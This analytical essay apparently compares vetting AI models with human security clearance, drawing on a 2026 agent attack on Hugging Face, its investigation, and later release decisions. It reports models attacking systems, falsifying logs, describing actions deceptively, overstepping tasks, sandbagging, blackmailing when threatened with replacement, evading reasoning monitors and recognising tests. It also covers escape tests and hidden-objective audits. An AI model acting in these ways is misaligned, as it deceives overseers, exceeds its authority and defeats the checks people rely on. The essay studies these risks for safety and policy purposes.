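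The records can't show whether the copies attacked because of the model's disposition or because of their situation, since almost all the attackers were copies of one model taking the same test. An experiment could separate the two by giving the internal model only solvable tasks and giving other models the impossible ones. It could also show some copies how to get in while hiding the other agents' messages. METR couldn't run the internal model, which OpenAI has since withdrawn even from its own researchers, and the investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

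OpenAI is responding to all three possibilities. It says it is setting stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development, isolating its test environments better and spending more on monitoring the models' reasoning. This is sensible when nobody knows how much each cause contributed, but it may also make it hard to tell from a later improvement which cause mattered most.

### Using GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate

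The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and could read only a small part themselves. They gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI.

Britain's foreign intelligence service made a similar mistake when it let Kim Philby handle a defector who could have exposed him. Sol had less reason to lie than Philby did, because the copies reading the transcripts hadn't taken part in the attack and had no career to protect. But they had the same weights as some of the attackers, so they may have shared whatever disposition led those copies to join.

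Sol made some ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. More worryingly, it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. One agent had submitted a malicious change, with a harmless-sounding description, to a private Hugging Face repository. The Sol agent that summarised this did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

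METR didn't catch Sol lying but can't rule out that it did. In a thread reposted by The Code, one of the investigators writes that they had no strong reason to think the AIs would try to sabotage the inquiry. Even without sabotage, a reader biased in the agents' favour could make their behaviour look better than it was.

Some of the findings depend on Sol more than others do. The count of about 1,200 agents on the board comes from a simple text search. The figure of 700 attackers, the reasons the agents gave and the count of three to six that considered alerting a human all depend on Sol's judgement. The finding that no agent alerted a human is probably one of the safer ones, because a bias in the agents' favour would not have led Sol to leave out an agent that did. Sol could still have missed one by accident.

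Another developer's model could have provided a more independent second reading. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the attack because safety restrictions had stopped closed models from analysing it, as co-founder Thomas Wolf explains in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. OpenAI lifted those restrictions on Sol for METR. An open model could also have run on OpenAI's own machines, keeping the transcripts there, though it might have understood them less well.

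The human investigators weren't fully independent either. They agreed on the inquiry's seven questions with OpenAI, but OpenAI chose the dates it covered, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says these redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions unless the report says otherwise. It also admits that it took care not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

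At least 96 of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified. The examples METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to detect. Sol's search missed some falsified entries that people later found, including some by the agent that had founded the message board.

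## Release decisions of September 2026: vetting a model instead of a person

Ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide whether a new model was trustworthy enough to release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Six days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had done badly in alignment tests. These decisions are about as close as AI companies come to ruling on a security clearance, but each company had trained the model it was judging and hoped to sell its services to millions of customers. An official who clears an engineer usually has no such stake in the result.

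### Why Anthropic rated the risk "low"

Anthropic's broadest alignment test is an automated audit that puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 got the best scores so far and was much less likely than other recent models to overstep its limits or do something hard to reverse. Anthropic had added longer tasks, scenarios modelled on real incidents, and impossible tasks, the kind that had set off much of the cheating among OpenAI's agents in July.

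Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports one worse result. In tests without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A disloyal employee could exploit a model that is too willing to help criminals, although this fault is different from disloyalty in the model itself.

"Low" is a slightly worse rating than Anthropic gave its models earlier in the summer. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 put the alignment risk of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, at "very low" and reported no new worries about Opus 5. By 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised the risk to "low", because recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made Anthropic less certain. Opus 5.5 therefore got its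 rating partly because of what other models had done. It would be unfair to judge a job applicant this way, but it is sensible for models that the same developer trains in similar ways.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives the argument behind the rating. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. If the misalignment is pervasive, nearly all the copies are untrustworthy at once, whereas context-dependent misalignment causes only the copies that encounter those situations to misbehave.

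| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of the risk | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

So Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards in the case where the copies would all fail together. Its overall rating depends heavily on that case being very unlikely.

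It gives four reasons for this conclusion, none of which it presents as strong enough to support it alone. Experience with earlier Anthropic models and the alignment assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". The arguments from experiments with training designed to go wrong and from the current models' actual training each support only "somewhat unlikely".

It is fair to combine several moderate reasons for trusting a model if the reasons are independent. Four independent reasons that each divide the odds of hidden misalignment by three would together divide them by 81, but if the same mistake could undermine all four, they might divide the odds by only three. Anthropic's reasons fall somewhere between these cases. Earlier models' good record and current models' good results both depend on Anthropic noticing misbehaviour, so a family of models that hid the same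 fault could pass on both counts.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 with GPT-6 Astra, the model it was meant to replace. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 kept only part of that improvement. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

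The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, didn't identify the evaluations. Without knowing which they were or how often the model failed, outsiders can't tell whether it was dangerous or just a bit worse than OpenAI wanted.

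Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that GPT-6.1 improved on earlier models by being less "lazy". This improvement may be connected with its faults, since a model that has learned to keep going until a job is finished might also be less inclined to stop and ask for permission. Jain spoke of a trade-off in safety and alignment, but the reports don't make clear whether it was this one.

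When OpenAI shelved the model, it lost an upgrade but still had GPT-6 Astra on sale. The timing was awkward, though, because Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day and OpenAI's developer conference was the next day.

The two companies used different tests and set their own standards, so we can't conclude from their decisions that Opus 5.5 is more trustworthy than GPT-6.1. Both also relied heavily on comparing a new model with earlier ones, a method that catches new faults well but can easily miss faults the old model also had.

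### Who decided, and what outsiders checked

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards for the most capable models. Senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Jain publicly explained the GPT-6.1 decision, but the press reports don't identify who made it.

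Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most major system cards, described Anthropic's process in *Claude Opus 4.6* in February 2026. By his account, one team tests the model, another criticises the findings, the Responsible Scaling Officer receives the result, and then the chief executive decides whatever he wants. Anthropic has since changed its reviews of risk reports, so parts of this account may be out of date.

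At both companies, the people who make the final decision also have reasons to want the model released. General Groves was in a similar position when he ordered Oppenheimer's clearance regardless of what was in the security files, because the bomb project needed him.

METR and a company called Frontier Design tested Opus 5.5 before its release. In the summary of its system card, Anthropic cites external testing to support its finding that the model is still far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers. That finding is about ability, and the summary doesn't mention any outside check of the "low" rating for misalignment.

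In June 2026, President Trump set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. CNA's *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6* reports that OpenAI limited that model's first release to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials were mainly looking for ways people might use the model to cause harm, such as cyberattacks and military misuse, whereas clearance investigators try to determine whether the applicant can be trusted.

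For a laboratory's own research, the decision to use a model internally matters more than the decision to release it. OpenAI could decide not to sell a model to customers and still use it for its own work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) points out that companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. An internal model may be able to reach the code, the safety tests and the weights of other models, and it gets much less outside scrutiny than a released one.

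Anthropic and OpenAI now both have some check before internal deployment. Anthropic's Risk Report covers a review at that stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers.

### What the companies released next

By mid-November both companies had released another model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed Anthropic's on 11 November. Anthropic's system card presented the alignment risk as an update to the previous assessment. Updating an assessment is much quicker than starting again, but any mistake in the original carries over. Martin and Mercer had warned about upgrades that get less scrutiny than the first version.

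OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 partly because that model gave users misleading reports, so the company seems to have released a model with some of the same fault. The fault may well be milder in the new model, but the published accounts of GPT-6.1 don't allow a comparison.

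### The parts of a clearance

A person who applies for a clearance goes through several kinds of check, and each has some counterpart for a model.

| For a person | For a model | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Life history | Records of its training and of earlier models | Very complete, but hard to interpret |
| References | Reviews by outside testers and by other models | Useful if the reviewer is independent |
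| Interview | Questions and staged temptations | Cheap to repeat, but the model may recognise them |
| Continuing checks | Monitoring of its actions and written reasoning | Better than for people, though reasoning is becoming a weaker guide |
| Fear of punishment | Retraining or withdrawal | Unreliable |

A developer can keep a record of everything a model read in training and every reward it received, which is a fuller history than any investigator has had of a person. But nobody can infer a model's dispositions from its training data. The conduct of earlier models is easier to understand, and Anthropic gives it a good deal of weight.

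**References.** Outside testers such as METR are the closest to independent referees. Models also act as referees for one another. Anthropic had Claude review its August risk assessment, and Mowshowitz wrote that Claude had done most of the evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6. Such reviews may catch errors in the argument, but they are weak evidence about a disposition the reviewer might share.

**Interview.** Asking a model about its intentions has limited value. In *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, Mowshowitz warns that models' answers about their own welfare depend heavily on the setting and could change a lot in another one. The same applies to answers about their loyalties. Delaney and colleagues instead recommend "honeypot" tests, which give the model what looks like a real chance to misbehave. The FBI tested Robert Hoffman, the retired submariner, in this way, but it could hardly test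 every sailor like this.

**Continuing checks.** OpenAI didn't learn of the Hugging Face attack until a week after it began. According to Asianet Newsable, new monitoring software is supposed to flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes. OpenAI says it now monitors all internal uses in which a model has tools.

Much of this monitoring depends on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Employers get far less insight into their staff's thinking, but this advantage may be shrinking. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that behaved better than its predecessor in tests but was harder to monitor through its reasoning. GPT-6.2 was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz thinks that, for now, a monitor with access to both the reasoning and the actions can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

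OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its test environments, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be kept apart from. This is a sensible response to the events of July. But if the testing models were trying to keep an escape route open, they could fail to report it, so OpenAI needs to check them too, for example by planting a weakness and seeing whether they report it.

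### Why punishment doesn't deter a copy

Deterrence works on a person who knows the penalty, cares about it, expects to be caught and will personally suffer it. Colonel Pash relied on all four conditions when he recommended warning Oppenheimer instead of replacing him.

A copy of a model meets few of these conditions. Its session will usually end before the developer retrains or withdraws the model, so the threat of either could only influence a copy that cared what happened to later copies.

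A developer shouldn't want a model to value its own survival. Such a model would have a reason to behave well while it expected misbehavior to be caught, but also a reason to resist when it learned that somebody planned to replace it. The threat of dismissal usually makes an employee more careful, whereas the threat of replacement led many of the models in Anthropic's 2025 scenarios to resort to blackmail.

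Training does use something like punishment, because it makes low-scoring behaviour less common. It works by changing the model's disposition, so it does not depend on the model fearing punishment. But it can change the wrong disposition. If training lowers the score only when a monitor catches an offence, the model may learn to evade detection instead of learning not to commit the offence.

Deterrence still works on employees who might steal, misuse or secretly modify a model. Delaney and colleagues treat such employees as a threat, alongside the model's own misbehaviour.

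### Models that know they are being tested

The biggest weakness in vetting models is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking an instruction or hiding relevant information. In tests, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%.

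Part of the thirtyfold improvement came from models behaving well because they thought somebody was watching. Their reasoning often included remarks that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this suspicion, the rate of covert action fell, and when they removed the suspicion, the rate rose. Nobody knows how much of the improvement would depend on this suspicion in real work.

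Evaluation awareness was still a problem in late 2026. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic lists as a main limitation of its risk assessment that awareness may be more common than it believes. Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always know when they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes its approach. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, since a model can suspect a test without being sure, and can suspect one when there isn't any. But it is probably the safer assumption for a laboratory to plan around.

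Awareness can also distort tests of ability. Some models may "sandbag", or deliberately do worse than they can. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did this in tests of biological knowledge, partly because outside testers disagreed. Sequitur Research found large improvements over GPT-6 Astra, while SecureBio found some improvements and some declines. The testers may also have disagreed because they used different tests. If Mowshowitz is right, awareness makes a model look both better behaved and less capable than it is, and both errors make it look safer to release.

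Human applicants always know when they are in an interview, so investigators look at how they behaved before they applied, when they had no reason to perform. Records of a model's ordinary work serve the same purpose and are probably the best remedy available, but a laboratory only gets them after it has given the model some access.

### Audits that would be impossible with people

A laboratory can vet a model in ways that no employer could vet a job candidate. It can run the same test thousands of times on fresh copies, changing one detail each time to find out which details affect the result. It can also examine and alter the model's internal activity, as researchers did when they suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's signs of recognising a test.

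A laboratory can even train a disloyal model on purpose to see whether its auditors catch it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in training would reward, even where users wouldn't want it. For example, it believed these systems preferred recipes with chocolate. The model also learned not to reveal its aim. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what the aim was.

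Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, using a mixture of interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), searches of the data and questioning. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. This matters for outside testers, who often get less access than the company's own staff.

AI agents did worse as auditors. In a follow-up later in 2025, Anthropic's agents identified the planted aim in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the method to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it doesn't disclose when asked.

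These audits measure how often a hidden aim gets caught, which security services have never been able to measure for spies. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a hidden aim, and audits never raise a false alarm. A clean result from an audit that catches 75% of such aims would lower the chance to 2.7%, while one from an audit that catches 42% would lower it only to 6.1%. But the catch rate for planted aims may not hold for natural ones. The polygraph studies had a similar weakness, because they mostly tested people who had committed pretend crimes. An auditor who knows there is something to find will also look harder than one who has just examined 20 sound models.

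### Are the two risks "functionally indistinguishable"?

Some researchers want governments to cover AI models under the programmes they already run for human insiders. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) make this case to the US government in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a June memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network.

Pistillo and colleagues start from the official definition of insider risk, which requires only authorised access and actions that could damage national security, whether or not anyone meant harm. AI models now have such access, including to classified Defense Department networks, and in tests they have leaked information, sabotaged work and lied about it. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a model that misbehaves in an artificial test won't necessarily do the same at work, but they conclude that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable"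 from the risk from people.

Most existing rules, however, refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover models. The memorandum recommends testing each model in the circumstances where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would limit the harm if both testing and monitoring failed. It also calls for rules on what conduct would disqualify a model and how to revoke its access. A month earlier, Apollo Research had argued that outside evaluators need deeper access to models' internals because models' awareness of being evaluated undermines the evaluators' tests. The failure of the fourth team in Anthropic's audit supports this argument.

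The claim holds for a single insider and a single harm. A leaked file does the same damage whether an analyst or a model leaked it, and the agency needs the same logs to find out how it happened. As Delaney and colleagues note, the EU's Code of Practice for developers already counts theft or sabotage by a model among the insider threats that companies must guard against.

The comparison between a model and a person is wrong about an agency's staff as a whole. Pistillo and colleagues don't discuss how copies share weights, which changes what several of their measures achieve. An agency that catches one disloyal analyst revokes one clearance and questions the analyst's friends. If it catches a copy leaking files, every other copy is a suspect until the agency can rule out a cause in the weights. One of the human measures they cite, approaching a person who seems to be on the path to a harmful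 act, makes little sense for a copy, because whatever an official says to it will have no effect on the others.

The proposal is still workable. An agency could keep a single insider programme and file its evidence on AI by model version, so that an incident in one office counts against the same model in every other office. It would also need a rule for how many copies to suspend, and for how long, while it looks for the cause.

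### What it costs to withdraw trust

An organisation can dismiss one of its 1,000 human researchers and keep the other 999, but withdrawing a model that runs as 1,000 copies removes all of them.

In principle this needn't make a laboratory more reluctant to act. Let p be the chance that a worker is untrustworthy, H the harm from keeping an untrustworthy one and C the cost of removing a sound one. Removal is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

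p > C / (C + H)

If keeping a bad worker does 99 times as much harm as losing a good one, the laboratory should act once the probability that the worker is bad passes 1%. With 1,000 copies of one model, both harms are 1,000 times as large, so the threshold is still 1%.

In practice, C rises faster than the number of copies, because colleagues can cover for one missing researcher but nobody can cover for a whole missing workforce. H may also rise faster, because bad copies can approve one another's work. A laboratory notices a missing workforce immediately, while the harm from bad copies may never happen, so it will be tempted to wait.

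OpenAI's response to the July attack fits this worry but doesn't prove it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved. That model had no customers, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which did, stayed in use. But the unreleased model was also the obvious one to remove, because it accounted for nearly all the attackers and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the rest.

The attack also delayed models that had nothing to do with it. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some for Astra, while it improved its isolation and monitoring. It did not restart one large training run until 28 August, and it held back some smaller ones for longer. After a spy scandal, an employer might also tighten the rules for everybody, but it wouldn't normally stop training its new recruits.

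A laboratory can restrict a suspect model instead of withdrawing it completely, much as the Army drafted Berkeley scientists under suspicion during the war and posted them where they could do no harm. The laboratory can take away the model's internet access or keep it off sensitive projects. It can also keep an older model ready to take over the essential work, but that model must be different enough not to have the same fault.

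A laboratory can also try to correct a model it has rejected, which is rarely possible with a spy. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI plans to keep the base of GPT-6.1 and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. This saves much of the cost of building the model. But those versions will start from the same weights, so OpenAI will have to check that the extra training removed the deception and didn't just make it harder to detect.
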